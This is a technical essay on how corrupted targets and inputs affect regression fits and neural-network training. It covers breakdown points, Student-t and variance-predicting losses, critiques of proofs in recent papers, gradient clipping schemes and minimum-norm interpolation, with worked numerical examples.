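Ghosh and Jana (2026) prove a general version of this for neural networks in Corollary 4.1.3 of *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*. The result covers noise densities whose logarithm is concave, including the Gaussian, Laplace and logistic. Under maximum likelihood, wrong targets have a bounded influence on the predictions exactly when the tails of the noise density fall exponentially, as they do for the Laplace and logistic distributions. Their influence on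 the estimated noise scale is unbounded for every density in the class.

The reason is short. Suppose that *z*·ψ(*z*) never exceeded some number *K*. Then ψ(*z*) would be at most *K*/*z*, so −log *f* would grow no faster than *K*·log *z*, and the density would fall no faster than a power of *z*. But a density with a concave logarithm falls at least exponentially, which is faster than any power. So *z*·ψ(*z*) must be unbounded. (Ghosh and Jana ask for strict concavity almost everywhere and count the Laplace distribution as an example. Its logarithm consists of two straight lines, so it fails the strict version, but the argument only needs the ordinary one.)

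Bounded influence on the predictions is also weaker than it sounds, because it describes only the effect of a tiny fraction of bad data. For example, the score of the logistic distribution is nearly proportional to the residual when the residual is small and levels off at ±1 when it is large. If 1% of the targets are wrong by 100,000 noise scales and the scale is known, the fitted center moves by about 0.03 noise scales, and moving the bad values further away does not change this.

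If the fit must also estimate the scale, the estimated scale rises about a thousandfold. The good residuals are all tiny relative to this scale, so they fall on the part of the score that behaves like least squares. The center then moves by about 20 noise scales, and it moves twice as far if the bad values are twice as far away. For distant errors, the movement is approximately 2ε²*d*. The influence function doesn't capture this movement because it keeps only terms proportional to ε. Ghosh and Jana therefore call training with logistic noise locally robust only when the scale is fixed. The Laplace fit avoids the problem because its score is ±1 at every scale.

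### Student-t noise: a breakdown point that depends on the tails

Student's *t* distribution has a parameter ν, its degrees of freedom, that sets the weight of the tails. With ν = 1 it is the Cauchy distribution, and as ν grows it approaches the bell curve. Apart from a constant, its negative logarithm is (ν + 1)/2 times log(1 + *z*²/ν), and

*z*·ψ(*z*) = (ν + 1)*z*²/(ν + *z*²),

which never reaches ν + 1. This changes what a bad value can do to the scale. If σ were to explode, the good residuals would shrink to nothing in fitted units and contribute nothing to the average. The bad values alone would have to bring it up to 1, and since each contributes less than ν + 1, they would have to make up more than a fraction 1/(ν + 1) of the data.

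According to Hennig, David Tyler proved in 1994 that the joint estimate of center and scale has a breakdown point of at least 1/(ν + 1), if one ignores the possibility that the scale falls to zero. This bound is one half for ν = 1, one sixth for ν = 5 and about 3% for ν = 30. When the scale is known, *On the Robustness and Asymptotic Properties for Maximum Likelihood Estimators of Parameters* (2017) gives the center a breakdown point of one half for every ν, in a version of the distribution that also allows skewness. Having to estimate the scale therefore lowers the protection. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* gives a closed formula for the scale alone, but describes the exact breakdown point as typically intractable for procedures that estimate both.

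*Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (2023) explains that a scale estimate can break down by falling to zero as well as by growing to infinity. For the *t* distribution, the estimate falls to zero when at least a fraction ν/(ν + 1) of the residuals are exactly zero, because the remaining residuals are too few to keep it above zero. With ν = 5, the model would have to fit at least five sixths of the targets exactly, which is unlikely for a straight line but easy for a very large network.

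All these figures assume that the inputs are correct. A single row with a far-away input can still dominate the fit, because the loss for missing its target grows without limit, though only logarithmically. He, Simpson and Wang (2000), in *Breakdown points of t-type regression estimators*, therefore apply a *t*-type likelihood to residuals weighted according to the inputs. They obtain a positive breakdown point that does not shrink as the number of coefficients grows, and the Cauchy version reaches one half.

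When the loss grows more slowly, an outlier must be farther away to break the fit, and Hennig measured how much farther in cluster analysis. The data were again 25 points around 0 and 25 around 5, fitted with a mixture of two distributions. Hennig added one outlier and moved it away until the fit merged the two real groups and used its other component for the outlier alone. This happened at about 15 with normal distributions, about 800 with *t* distributions with ν = 3, and about 3.8 million with ν = 1. Every fit eventually failed because the model could use one of its components for the outlier. The bound of 1/(ν + 1) prevents only the loss of every component at once.

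### Choosing the degrees of freedom

The protection depends on ν, so how ν is chosen matters. Ng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Student's T*, compared fixed values of ν with several ways of estimating it from the data. One simulation had 300 rows and 80 coefficients, and the targets were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. They then replaced between 10% and 30% of the targets, half with 5 and half with −5. With 10% replaced, their preferred method for estimating ν gave smaller errors than least squares. With 30% replaced, all three estimation methods did about as badly as least squares, while an adaptive version of Huber's method did better.

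The kurtosis of the targets suggests why. Kurtosis is a common measure of heavy tails, defined as the average fourth power of the deviations divided by the squared variance, and it is 3 for a bell curve. At 10% contamination the targets have a kurtosis of about 5.6, so they look heavy-tailed and the likelihood favors a small ν. At 30% the bad values are so common that the kurtosis falls to about 2.8. The targets no longer look heavy-tailed, and the likelihood favors a very large ν, which turns the *t* fit back into least squares. Fixing ν in advance avoids this, but the fit loses some accuracy if the guess is poor.

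A flexible model can also make the noise look less heavy-tailed than it is. In a simulation with 210 rows, 120 coefficients and noise generated with ν = 2, Ng and colleagues found that the best fixed value of ν was 7. With so many coefficients, the model fitted part of the extreme errors, so the residuals had lighter tails than the noise. A neural network is far more flexible, so its training residuals are a poor guide to the tails of the noise.

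In neural networks, the *t* distribution has nevertheless done well on ordinary data. Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*, tested it in Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single value for each. They trained small networks on artificial data with Gaussian, skewed and heavy-tailed noise, and on two real tasks, predicting a power plant's output and German electricity demand. A *t* likelihood with ν fixed at 5 generally predicted better than a Gaussian one, even when the noise was Gaussian. This is good evidence for *t* as a default but weak evidence about gross errors, since the artificial noise had a set standard deviation and included no planted gross errors. The one-sixth bound for ν = 5 does not carry over directly, because these networks take the scale from the spread of their sampled predictions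 instead of solving for it from the residuals.

### Networks that predict a variance for each input

So far σ has been one number for the whole data set. Many networks instead have two outputs, a prediction μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*) that may differ from input to input. The usual loss is the Gaussian one, which for each row is half of

log σ²(*x*) + *r*²/σ²(*x*).

If a network can choose the variance at a bad row without affecting other rows, the loss there is smallest when σ = |*r*|, where *r* is the residual, and its value is then log |*r*| + ½. The gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction has magnitude |*r*|/σ², which becomes 1/|*r*|, so a target that is wrong by 1000 pulls on the prediction a thousandth as strongly as one that is wrong by 1. The network has in effect replaced the squared loss with a logarithmic one, much like the Cauchy loss, but the variance it estimates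 at that input is enormous.

Real networks cannot fully isolate a single row, so correct rows with similar inputs share the inflated variance. If σ has risen from 1 to 1000 there, their pull on the prediction falls by a factor of a million. *CAAL* (2026), a study of atmospheric data, describes more generally how dividing the residual by a large predicted variance weakens the training of the prediction in noisy regions.

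Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) report that earlier work blamed the effect for inaccurate predictions and inflated variances, but that they generally did not see it in their experiments. On a benchmark of molecular properties, networks that predicted a variance were about as accurate as networks with one common noise level. The mean absolute error was 25.4 against 26.6 for one property and 5.89 against 5.64 for another. However, this is ordinary benchmark data, where few targets are wild enough to inflate the variance as in the example above.

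Jordahn and colleagues worry more about the opposite failure, in which the predicted variance shrinks towards zero. A large network can fit its training targets exactly, and the loss then keeps falling as the variance shrinks. To prevent this, they train the predictions first, freeze that part of the network, and fit the variance on data held back from training. This should work, but the variance is still fitted with the Gaussian loss, so a gross error in the held-back data would still inflate it. The error could no longer move the predictions, however.

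Another option is to replace the Gaussian with a *t* distribution, whose heavier tails should reduce the effect of outliers. *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* (2025) proposes networks that output a center, a scale and the degrees of freedom ν for each input. However, the network may learn a large ν, and the bound of 1/(ν + 1) then guarantees very little.

### A zero breakdown point for neural networks

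For a neural network, it is not obvious which quantity should be used to judge breakdown. The weights are a poor choice because swapping two hidden units changes them without changing any prediction. Weights can even diverge while the predictions stay ordinary. For example, Müller and Schäfer study curves such as α + exp(β*t*) observed at positive times, where the exponential shrinks to zero as β goes to minus infinity.

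Ghosh and Jana therefore define breakdown through the outputs. They consider a sequence of contaminated distributions in which the bad targets move further and further away. The fit breaks down if the largest prediction at the training inputs or the scale σ goes to infinity along this sequence. The breakdown point is the largest contaminated fraction, up to one half, at which neither can happen. They assume σ stays above some small positive number, so a scale that collapses to zero does not count as breakdown.

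This definition also settles the first section's problem of a network whose outputs cannot leave a fixed interval. When a target goes to infinity, its residual and the σ estimated under a Gaussian likelihood do too. The network therefore breaks down even though its predictions stay finite.

The drawback is that the definition does not distinguish bad predictions from an exploding noise scale. A network trained with Laplace noise counts as broken when its estimated noise scale explodes, even if its predictions are nearly perfect. The claim in the paper's introduction of a zero breakdown point "of the resulting predictions" is therefore stronger than the definition supports.

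According to Theorem 5.1 of the paper, maximum-likelihood training has a breakdown point of zero in this sense. The result holds for any noise density with a concave logarithm, when contamination affects the same fraction ε of targets at every training input. The theorem also gives a breakdown point of one half for an alternative training loss, which a later section examines.

The published proof of the zero half does not work as written. It places the bad targets at a single point *y* and lets *y* go to infinity. The density at *y* then goes to zero, and its logarithm goes to minus infinity. The loss has a minus sign in front of the logarithm, so it goes to plus infinity, not to minus infinity as in Equation S14. This contamination also violates the theorem's assumption A1, which requires the bad targets to have a probability density, because a distribution concentrated at a single point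 has none.

Besides correcting the sign, the proof has to compare how fast the loss of a given fit grows with how fast the loss of the best fit grows. Both go to infinity, so a loss that goes to infinity does not by itself show that the fit breaks down.

The paper already contains everything needed for a repair. Let the bad targets be uniform on the interval from *m* to *m* + 1, which Ghosh and Jana list as a permitted contamination, and let *m* grow.

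Suppose first that the fit does not break down. All predictions at the training inputs then stay between −*B* and *B*, and σ stays below some limit *S*, for every *m*. One of the paper's lemmas states that the noise density is at most exp(−*a*|*z*| + *b*) for some constants *a* > 0 and *b*. Each bad target therefore adds at least *a*(*m* − *B*)/*S* to the loss, apart from a constant. The good targets cannot offset this, since their loss has a lower limit. The average loss thus grows at least as fast as

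ε·*a*·*m*/*S*,

that is, linearly in *m*. For Gaussian noise it grows with the square of *m*.

With the true predictions and σ = *m*, every bad target lies about one scale unit from its prediction, where the density is a fixed positive number. The good targets lie close to their predictions on this scale. Each observation therefore adds log *m* plus an amount that stays bounded on average, so the total negative log-likelihood grows only like log *m*.

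For any ε > 0, a linear function of *m* eventually exceeds log *m*. Once it does, the alternative fit has a lower loss than any fit within the limits, so the best fit must lie outside them. Some prediction or the scale must therefore go to infinity, and the breakdown point is zero.

The argument does not show whether the predictions, the fitted scale or both diverge, but this is easy to work out for particular noise distributions. With Gaussian noise, the best prediction at each input is the mean of the contaminated targets, which grows like ε*m*. A network with an ordinary linear last layer can match this mean by rescaling its output and adding a constant, so the predictions and the scale both diverge. With Laplace noise, the best prediction is the median. For ε = 1%, the median is only about 0.01 noise scales from the truth and stays there as *m* grows, while the fitted scale goes to infinity.

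## What a corrupted observation does during neural-network training

The breakdown theorem for networks compares the losses of finished fits. Training produces a fit through thousands of small weight updates, and a wrong target enters every update that uses its row. Whether a safeguard works depends on where it interrupts this process.

### One wrong target, one update

Ghosh and Jana illustrate their theory with a network that has one input, one hidden unit and four weights (counting the added constants, called biases, as weights). The hidden unit multiplies the input by *w*, adds *b*, and applies the sigmoid function φ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output layer multiplies the result by *v* and adds *c*:

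prediction = *c* + *v*·φ(*b* + *w*·*x*).

The parameters are *b* = 1, *w* = 1, *c* = 2 and *v* = 1.5. At the input *x* = −1, the hidden unit receives 0, φ(0) is 0.5, and the prediction is 2.75. This calculation from input to output is the forward pass. Suppose the correct target is also 2.75, but the file contains 1002.75, so the residual is 1000.

Backpropagation works backwards from the residual to find how the loss changes with each weight. If the loss is half the squared residual, its derivative with respect to a weight is

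−(residual) × (derivative of the prediction with respect to that weight).

The second factor does not involve the target, so every weight that affects the prediction at this input receives a gradient proportional to the error. The same is true in deep networks, because backpropagation computes each layer's gradients by multiplying those of the layer above, and the residual is a factor in all of them.

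Each training step subtracts the gradient times a small number, the learning rate, from the weights. With a learning rate of 0.01, the bad row alone changes the weights as follows.

| Weight | Old value | Derivative of the prediction | Gradient of the loss | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* (output bias) | 2 | 1 | −1000 | 12 |
| *v* (output weight) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −500 | 6.5 |
| *b* (hidden bias) | 1 | 0.375 | −375 | 4.75 |
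| *w* (hidden weight) | 1 | −0.375 | 375 | −2.75 |

The prediction at an input of −1 rises from 2.75 to 18.5. The prediction at an input of 3 also rises, from 3.5 to 12.2, even if the data there are perfect, because both predictions depend on the same four weights.

In the second update, the hidden unit receives 7.5 at the bad row, where the sigmoid is almost flat, so the gradient for *b* shrinks from 375 to about 3.5. The gradient for *c* is still 984. After one step, the hidden layer has nearly stopped learning from this input, and almost all of the remaining correction happens in the output layer.

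Training usually averages the gradients of a small batch of rows, so in a batch of 32 the bad row's gradient has 1/32 of the weight it would have alone. An error 32 times larger cancels this reduction. Werner adds that drawing batches at random offers no protection over a long training run, since the bad row is almost certain to be drawn eventually.

### Leverage depends on the weights

In a linear regression, an error in one target moves each prediction by the error times an entry of the hat matrix. Ghosh and Jana derive a counterpart for networks. Let *g*(*x*) be the list of derivatives of the prediction at *x* with respect to all the weights, such as the third column of the table above, and let *G* be the matrix whose rows are these lists for the training inputs. If a tiny share of the target distribution at row *i* moves to the value *t*, the influence on the prediction at *x* under Gaussian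 noise is

(*t* − prediction at *x*ᵢ) × *g*(*x*)ᵀ(*G*ᵀ*G*)⁺*g*(*x*ᵢ).

The sign ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which exists even when some weights are redundant. For a straight line, *g*(*x*) is (1, *x*), and the second factor is the ordinary hat-matrix entry. For a network, the gradients with respect to the weights replace the inputs. The first factor grows without limit as *t* grows, so the influence of a wrong target is unbounded unless the second factor is zero.

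Different weights can give the same predictions, so the influence on the weights may not be unique. The influence on the prediction at *x* is unique, provided that *g*(*x*) is a combination of the gradients at the training inputs. The derivation assumes smooth activation functions, but many networks use ReLU, which returns 0 for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so it has a kink at zero. Ghosh and Jana treat ReLU as the limit of ever sharper smooth curves and obtain the same formula.

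A ReLU network that we can solve by hand shows what the formula means. Let the training inputs be −5, −4, and so on up to 4. The targets are 0 for the five negative inputs and 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 for the others. A network with one ReLU unit fits them exactly:

prediction = 2·max(0, *x* + 0.5).

The unit is inactive on the five left-hand rows, so *g* there contains only the derivative for the output bias. By the formula, the left side behaves like a separate fit of a constant, with a leverage of 1/5 for each row. The right side behaves like a separate straight line through the inputs 0 to 4, with the same leverages as the five-point line in the second section. Adding *D* to the last target therefore moves the prediction there by 0.6*D* and the prediction at 0 by −0.2*D*, and does not change the predictions on the left side.

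This describes the least-squares fit exactly for positive *D* up to about 2.9. For larger errors, moving the kink gives a lower loss. With *D* = 1000, the best fit has its kink just below the input 3. It predicts 1.125 for all eight rows to the left of the kink, then rises steeply and passes exactly through the last two points. At an input of 3.5, it predicts 508 instead of the correct value, 8.

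The bad row's leverage has risen from 0.6 to 1 because the wrong target changed the fitted weights, and leverage in a network depends on those weights as well as on the inputs. In linear regression, leverage depends only on the inputs, so a wrong target cannot change it. The influence function describes the network near its clean fit, so it misses this effect.

### Why Werner's definition forbids early stopping

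Werner defines the breakdown point of a neural network by the size of its weights throughout training. It is the smallest fraction *m*/*n* for which the size of the weights has no upper limit, where *m* of the *n* training rows can be replaced with arbitrary values and the limit must hold over all possible replacements and all numbers of epochs (passes through the data).

The definition allows unlimited epochs because many training methods restrict how far the weights can move in one step. Gradient clipping, for example, shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, a learning rate of 0.001 and 10,000 steps, no data set can move the weights by more than 10. If the definition were based only on the final weights of such a run, every clipped network would have a perfect breakdown point, like the slope in the first section that clipping kept in a fixed range.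 Werner notes that even a method that stopped right after initialization would never break down, although it would have learned nothing.

Early stopping can still limit the damage. If a bad target slowly pulls a bias from 0 towards 10,000 and the correct value is 5, the bias passes 5 on the way, and stopping there gives a good model. But knowing when to stop requires some trustworthy data.

As noted in the third section, weights can diverge while the predictions remain ordinary, which is a weakness of Werner's definition. This can happen even with clean data. If the correct targets jump from 0 to 1 at some input, a sigmoid unit fits slightly better the steeper it is, so its weight keeps growing as long as training continues. By Werner's definition, this network has broken down even though none of its training data is corrupted.

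### Bounded gradients and the pull of the clean rows

Proposition 3.1 of Werner's paper gives regression networks a breakdown point of 1/*n* for wrong targets. It assumes that the output can take arbitrarily large values, that the loss grows without limit as the residual grows, and that its gradient does not fall back to zero for large residuals. It also assumes that training averages the gradients of all rows, including the largest.

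The proof has two parts. The first covers losses with unbounded gradients, such as the squared loss. As in the one-step example above, a large enough error pushes the output weights past any limit in the first update. The penalty on large weights that many networks use does not prevent this, because its strength is fixed and the error can always be larger.

Three methods keep gradients bounded: a loss whose slope levels off, such as Huber's; gradient clipping; and resilient backpropagation, which Werner describes as moving each weight by a fixed amount and using only the sign of its gradient. Werner argues that even with these methods, a bad target contributes the largest possible gradient at every step. Over unlimited epochs, these constant contributions would add up and send the output weights to infinity.

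This argument leaves out the other rows. Werner's framework explicitly covers networks in which some connections stay frozen at zero, so it allows every weight except the output bias to be frozen this way. The network then predicts the same number for every input, and training it with Huber's loss is the location problem from the second section. In that problem the clean targets counteract the corrupted ones, and the breakdown point is about one half, as Mizera and Müller note. Proposition 3.1 is therefore false as a statement about all networks with bounded gradients. Werner kept the faulty step unchanged in the version published in 2024.

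For some networks, however, the conclusion is right for a different reason. Suppose the ten-row ReLU network is trained with the sum of absolute residuals, which has a bounded slope. The true curve then has a total loss of *D*, the residual of the bad row. A network that predicts 0 for the first eight rows and passes exactly through the last two has a total loss of 9, however large *D* is. The best fit therefore has a loss of at most 9, so it must pass within 9 of every target, including the bad one. As *D* increases, this one bad target in ten makes the slope between the last two rows grow without limit.

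When the loss has a bounded slope, the breakdown point depends on whether the network can reach the bad target while adding only a limited amount to the loss on the other rows. A network with a spare kink near the bad row can do this, but a bias alone cannot, nor can a straight line with enough well-spread, correct inputs. Ghosh and Jana cite Werner for a narrower claim, that convex losses such as the absolute error have a breakdown point of zero in regression problems with leverage points. For linear models, this is the old result about corrupted inputs, and it still holds.

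### What clipping protects depends on where it happens

Werner treats clipping as one method, but its effect depends on whether it happens before or after the gradients are summed. Suppose we train only the output bias, with squared loss, on 100 targets. Of these, 99 lie close to 0 and average 0, and one is wrong by 1,000,000.

Without clipping, the fit is the mean, so the bias ends up 10,000 too high. Clipping the summed gradient gives the same fit, because the summed gradient is zero only at the mean and shortening it does not change where it is zero. Clipping only slows training. With a threshold of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, each step moves the bias by at most 0.01, so reaching the mean takes about a million steps. Resilient backpropagation with the squared loss also ends up at the mean, because the sign of the summed gradient changes only there. For both methods, Werner's value of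 1/*n* is correct in this example.

Clipping each example's gradient at 1 before adding them up limits the bad row's upward pull on the bias *c* to 1. Each of the 99 clean rows pulls it back with an average force of *c*, so the forces balance at *c* = 1/99, about 0.01. A target that is wrong by a billion now has the same effect, because its gradient is also clipped to 1.

Many training programs do something in between and clip the average gradient of each batch. If the 100 rows are split into ten batches of ten, the batch with the bad row pulls with a force of 1, the nine clean batches pull back with *c* each, and the bias settles at 1/9, or about 0.11. This looks almost as good, but a single bad row now corrupts the gradient of its whole batch. If the bad rows all err in the same direction, the fit breaks down when about half of the batches contain one, which happens with random batches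 of ten when 7 of the 100 rows are bad.

| What training clips, at a threshold of 1 | Final error of the bias with one bad row | Bad rows needed for breakdown, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 1 |
| The gradient summed over all rows | 10,000, after about a million steps | 1 |
| The average gradient of each random batch of ten | 0.11 | 7 |
| Each row's gradient | 0.01 | 50 |

The fraction of bad rows that batch clipping can tolerate is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size. For a large data set, the limit is about 2.1% with batches of 32 and about 0.27% with batches of 256.

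In a linear model, clipping each row's gradient also guards against wrong inputs. A row's gradient is its residual times its input vector, so capping the gradient's length at τ is the same as using Huber's loss with a cutoff of τ divided by the input vector's length. In the five-point example, no single row can then move the fitted line arbitrarily far, whatever its input and target. As with the input-weighted methods in the second section, the protection probably weakens as the number of coefficients grows.

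### Recent work on clipping

*Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (Nobile and Grohs, 2026) reports that the computation needed to clip each example's gradient has so far confined the method to differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit what a trained model can reveal about any single person in its data. Nobile and Grohs tested it against ordinary clipping on a simple quadratic problem with heavy-tailed noise, using batches of 64. It did better at all three noise levels, and heavier tails hardly slowed it down, though they slowed ordinary clipping considerably.

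They also trained GPT-2, a language model with about 124 million weights, adding up the gradients of several small batches before each update. The common practice is to clip only the sum. Clipping each small batch's gradient before adding it improved training with almost no extra computation. This fits the table above, in which clipping earlier protects better.

Nobile and Grohs do not prove guarantees against corrupted rows. They assume heavy-tailed noise under which gradients are still correct on average, and gross errors can violate that assumption. Their threshold also rises with an example's position in the batch, so an example near the end can have a larger effect than one at the start.

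Work on distributed training deals more directly with gross errors, because several computers each send a gradient and some of them may send arbitrary values. One defense, centered clipping, starts from an estimate of the average and clips each gradient's distance from it. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) shows that this amounts to gradient descent on a Huber loss. A very large threshold gives the ordinary average, which is not robust, and a threshold near zero returns the starting estimate. The threshold that earlier guarantees require depends on the variance of the honest gradients, which nobody can compute without knowing which gradients are honest.

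*Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* (2026) proves a bound for an adversary who sees each gradient and may replace up to *q* of the *T* gradients used in training with arbitrary vectors. If the noise has finite variance, the slowest-shrinking part of the bound is proportional to the square root of *q*/*T*, apart from a small term for the chance of failure, and does not depend on the size of the false gradients. But if training uses one row at a time and one row in a hundred is bad, *q*/*T* stays at 1% however long training lasts, so more epochs do not remove the error. The method also requires an upper limit on *q* in advance, because the clipping threshold and learning rate depend on it.

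In experiments, the main difficulty is choosing the clipping threshold. *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (2023) compared training methods on linear and logistic regression with increasing shares of corrupted samples, averaging over 100 runs. Ordinary training was not robust to the corruption, and methods based on Huber's loss suffered badly from it. Clipping at a constant threshold was robust, but it converged slowly on linear regression and needed careful tuning. The paper proposes setting the threshold at a quantile of the gradient lengths, so that it adapts during training.

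Most of the remaining evidence comes from classification, where a wrong label can only be one of a few categories, so no error is arbitrarily large. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) trained models without backpropagation, using only changes in the loss, on data with between 0% and 90% of the labels wrong. Clipping improved test accuracy until half of the labels were wrong, and mislabeled examples triggered it significantly more often than correctly labeled ones.

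*Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) is less optimistic. It reports a 2020 finding that clipping the gradients of the weights does not effectively counter wrong labels, because clipping limits the influence of outliers without removing it. The remedy proposed in 2020 was to change what gets clipped so that the influence of badly fitted examples fades. The two papers can both be right, since clipping may help without being enough. There is less evidence on regression networks. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) finds that very few works have considered how outliers affect the convergence of training.

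### Wrong inputs and bounded activations

The effect of an error in an input depends on the network's design. The gradient for a first-layer weight is the input times the error term that backpropagation passes down to the hidden unit. Werner states in Proposition 3.3 that a single row with a wrong input is enough for breakdown if, at the initial weights, this error term shrinks more slowly than the input grows. The gradient is then unbounded, so one update can move the first-layer weights arbitrarily far.

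The ReLU network 2·max(0, *x* + 0.5) shows both possibilities. Suppose somebody typed 400 instead of 4 for the last input and left the correct target of 9. The network predicts 801, the residual is −792, and the gradient for the hidden weight is 792 × 2 × 400 = 633,600. If the typist had entered −400, the unit would be inactive and its gradient exactly zero. The output bias would still have a nonzero gradient, but it would come from a residual of 9, which is an ordinary value.

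Werner notes that the protection may be temporary, because updates from the other rows can change the hidden weight until the unit becomes active at the bad input. After a huge first update, all of the network's predictions may become enormous, not only the one for the bad row, or its units may end up in flat regions where ordinary backpropagation can no longer move them. Because the outcome depends so much on the architecture and the starting weights, Werner offers no general formula for the breakdown point under input contamination.

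Sigmoid units are safer in this respect. As the input grows, the slope of the sigmoid falls exponentially, much faster than the input rises, so the gradient for the hidden weight goes to zero. The output layer receives a number between 0 and 1 however large the input is. In the four-weight network at the start of this section, if the input −1 is mistyped as 1000, the network predicts 3.5 where the recorded target is 2.75, so the residual is only −0.75. The row acts like a row with a slightly wrong target on the flat part of the sigmoid.

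The sigmoid does not limit the effect of a wrong target, however. The last layer of a regression network is normally linear so that it can produce any number, and the derivative of the prediction with respect to the output bias is always 1. The whole residual therefore reaches that bias, even if the hidden units are bounded. Werner's simulations, described in a later section, show the same contrast.

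Liu's 1993 paper *Robust Parameter Estimation and Model Selection for Neural Network Regression* made a stronger claim, that ordinary backpropagation with sigmoid units is robust to corrupted inputs but not to corrupted targets. The argument uses the influence function, which contains the same product of residual, input and sigmoid slope. Liu tested the claim by fitting a network with four hidden units to 90 noisy points on a sine curve, plus 10 points with inputs far to the right. The fit to the good points hardly changed. In a second data set, Liu drew seven of 100 targets at random between 1 and 2, and the fitted curve shifted upwards.

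The part about targets is correct. The part about inputs holds for a single input, as in Liu's test, but fails for two or more. A sigmoid unit is flat only where the weighted sum of its inputs is far from zero, and with several inputs the sum can stay near zero even when the inputs are very large. For example, suppose a unit computes φ(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and a row contains two lengths of 3 meters each. If someone enters both in millimeters, the row becomes (3000, 3000). The difference is still 0, where the sigmoid is steepest, with a slope of 0.25. The derivative of the unit's output with respect to each first-layer weight therefore grows from 0.75 to 750.

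This derivative grows without limit as inputs of this kind get larger, and the row's influence on the weights can grow with it. This can happen even when the row's target is correct, since an ordinary nonzero residual is enough. Recording a whole row in the wrong units of measurement is a common mistake, and when inputs are correlated, as two measurements of the same object are, the weighted sum in some hidden unit is likely to nearly cancel.

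## Networks large enough to fit every training point

A model with more adjustable weights than training rows can usually fit every training target exactly, including the wrong ones. This is called interpolation. Many modern networks are this large and still predict well on new data. Size can greatly dilute the effect of a gross error, but that effect still has no upper limit, and the same dilution can weaken what the model learns from the correct rows.

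### The smallest of many exact fits

A linear model with two coefficients and no constant term fits a single training row with inputs 3 and 4 and target 25 exactly whenever 3*a* + 4*b* = 25. Gradient descent that starts from zero arrives at *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Each step adds a multiple of the row's inputs to the coefficients, so it can only reach multiples of (3, 4), and only one of those fits. With more rows, it can reach any linear combination of their input vectors, and again exactly one of these fits every target. The fit it reaches is called the minimum-norm solution. Most theory on exact linear fits to noisy data concerns this solution, though *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) also studies fits that are smallest by other measures.

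If the target of 25 is wrong by *D*, the coefficients change by 0.12*D* and 0.16*D*. In general, the minimum-norm coefficients are *X*ᵀ(*XX*ᵀ)⁻¹*y*, so the prediction at any input is a weighted sum of the targets. As in ordinary least squares, the weights depend only on the inputs. A large enough *D* therefore moves the prediction past any bound unless the bad row's weight is zero. At the bad row's input, that weight is 1 because the fit passes through its own target.

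Kernel regression has the same property. It measures the similarity between a new input and every training input with a function called the kernel, then sums the similarities, each multiplied by a coefficient. For an exact fit, the coefficients are *K*⁻¹*y*, where *K* holds the similarities among the training inputs, so the predictions are again linear in the targets. This matters for networks because, under certain conditions, a very wide network trains almost like a kernel method with a fixed kernel. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) writes out the whole course of kernel training, and the targets enter linearly at every moment, with or without a penalty on the size of the fit. Stopping early or adding a penalty therefore changes the weights without capping the effect of *D*. *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression* (2025)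 uses the same linearity for smoothing splines, which are flexible curves with a penalty on roughness. Its limit on the damage depends on the assumption that corrupted targets stay within a fixed range.

### Double descent

The weight can be very small. Suppose that all inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers, with *n* rows and *p* coefficients. To absorb an error *D* in one row, the coefficients must move by roughly *D* times that row's input vector divided by its squared length. The squared length is about *p*, so the movement has a length of about *D*/√*p*, and a new random input multiplies it by a standard Gaussian number. The fit must also keep passing through the other targets, which makes the movement a little longer. Averaging over random training inputs gives a shift at a new input with a standard deviation of about

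*D* / √(*p* − *n* − 1).

With *n* = 50, *p* = 3000 and an error of *D* = 100, the prediction shifts by about 1.8. An error of 10,000 would shift it by about 184.

For models with fewer coefficients than rows, the typical shift is *D* times the square root of *p*/(*n*(*n* − *p* − 1)), where *D* is the size of the error, *p* the number of coefficients and *n* the number of rows. With 50 rows and an error of 100, the typical shift is 4.8 for 5 coefficients, 12 for 20 and 47 for 45. It has no finite value right around 50 coefficients, then falls to 33 at 60 and 14 at 100.

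As a model grows, its error on new data often falls, rises towards the point where the model can just fit every row, and then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) credits its discovery to Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, and reports that later work on neural networks found a higher peak when more of the labels were wrong. The peak arises because a model with exactly as many coefficients as rows has only one exact fit, which may need huge coefficients to reach every target. A larger model has many exact fits, including some with much smaller coefficients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that larger models do not always predict better, because the curve also depends on the noise, the signal, the features and the optimizer.

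A minimum-norm fit with a vast number of irrelevant inputs gives each training target little weight in its predictions at new points. This reduces the effect of a gross error, but also that of the correct targets, so the predictions shrink towards zero.

### Why a robust loss or trimming no longer helps

The squared, absolute, Huber and Tukey losses are all zero when the residual is zero and positive otherwise, although Tukey's loss stops growing beyond a cutoff. An exact fit therefore minimizes all four. An interpolating model can fit a bad target without making any other residual larger, so even a robust loss creates no trade-off between fitting bad targets and fitting good ones.

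Huber's loss may even lead to the same exact fit as the squared loss. Each gradient step is still a combination of the training inputs, so if training starts from zero and reaches an exact fit, that fit is the minimum-norm solution. Huber's loss can also fail to help without interpolation. In *Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance*, Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues (2023) studied regression with many inputs and outliers and found conditions under which the best-tuned Huber loss does no better than the squared loss.

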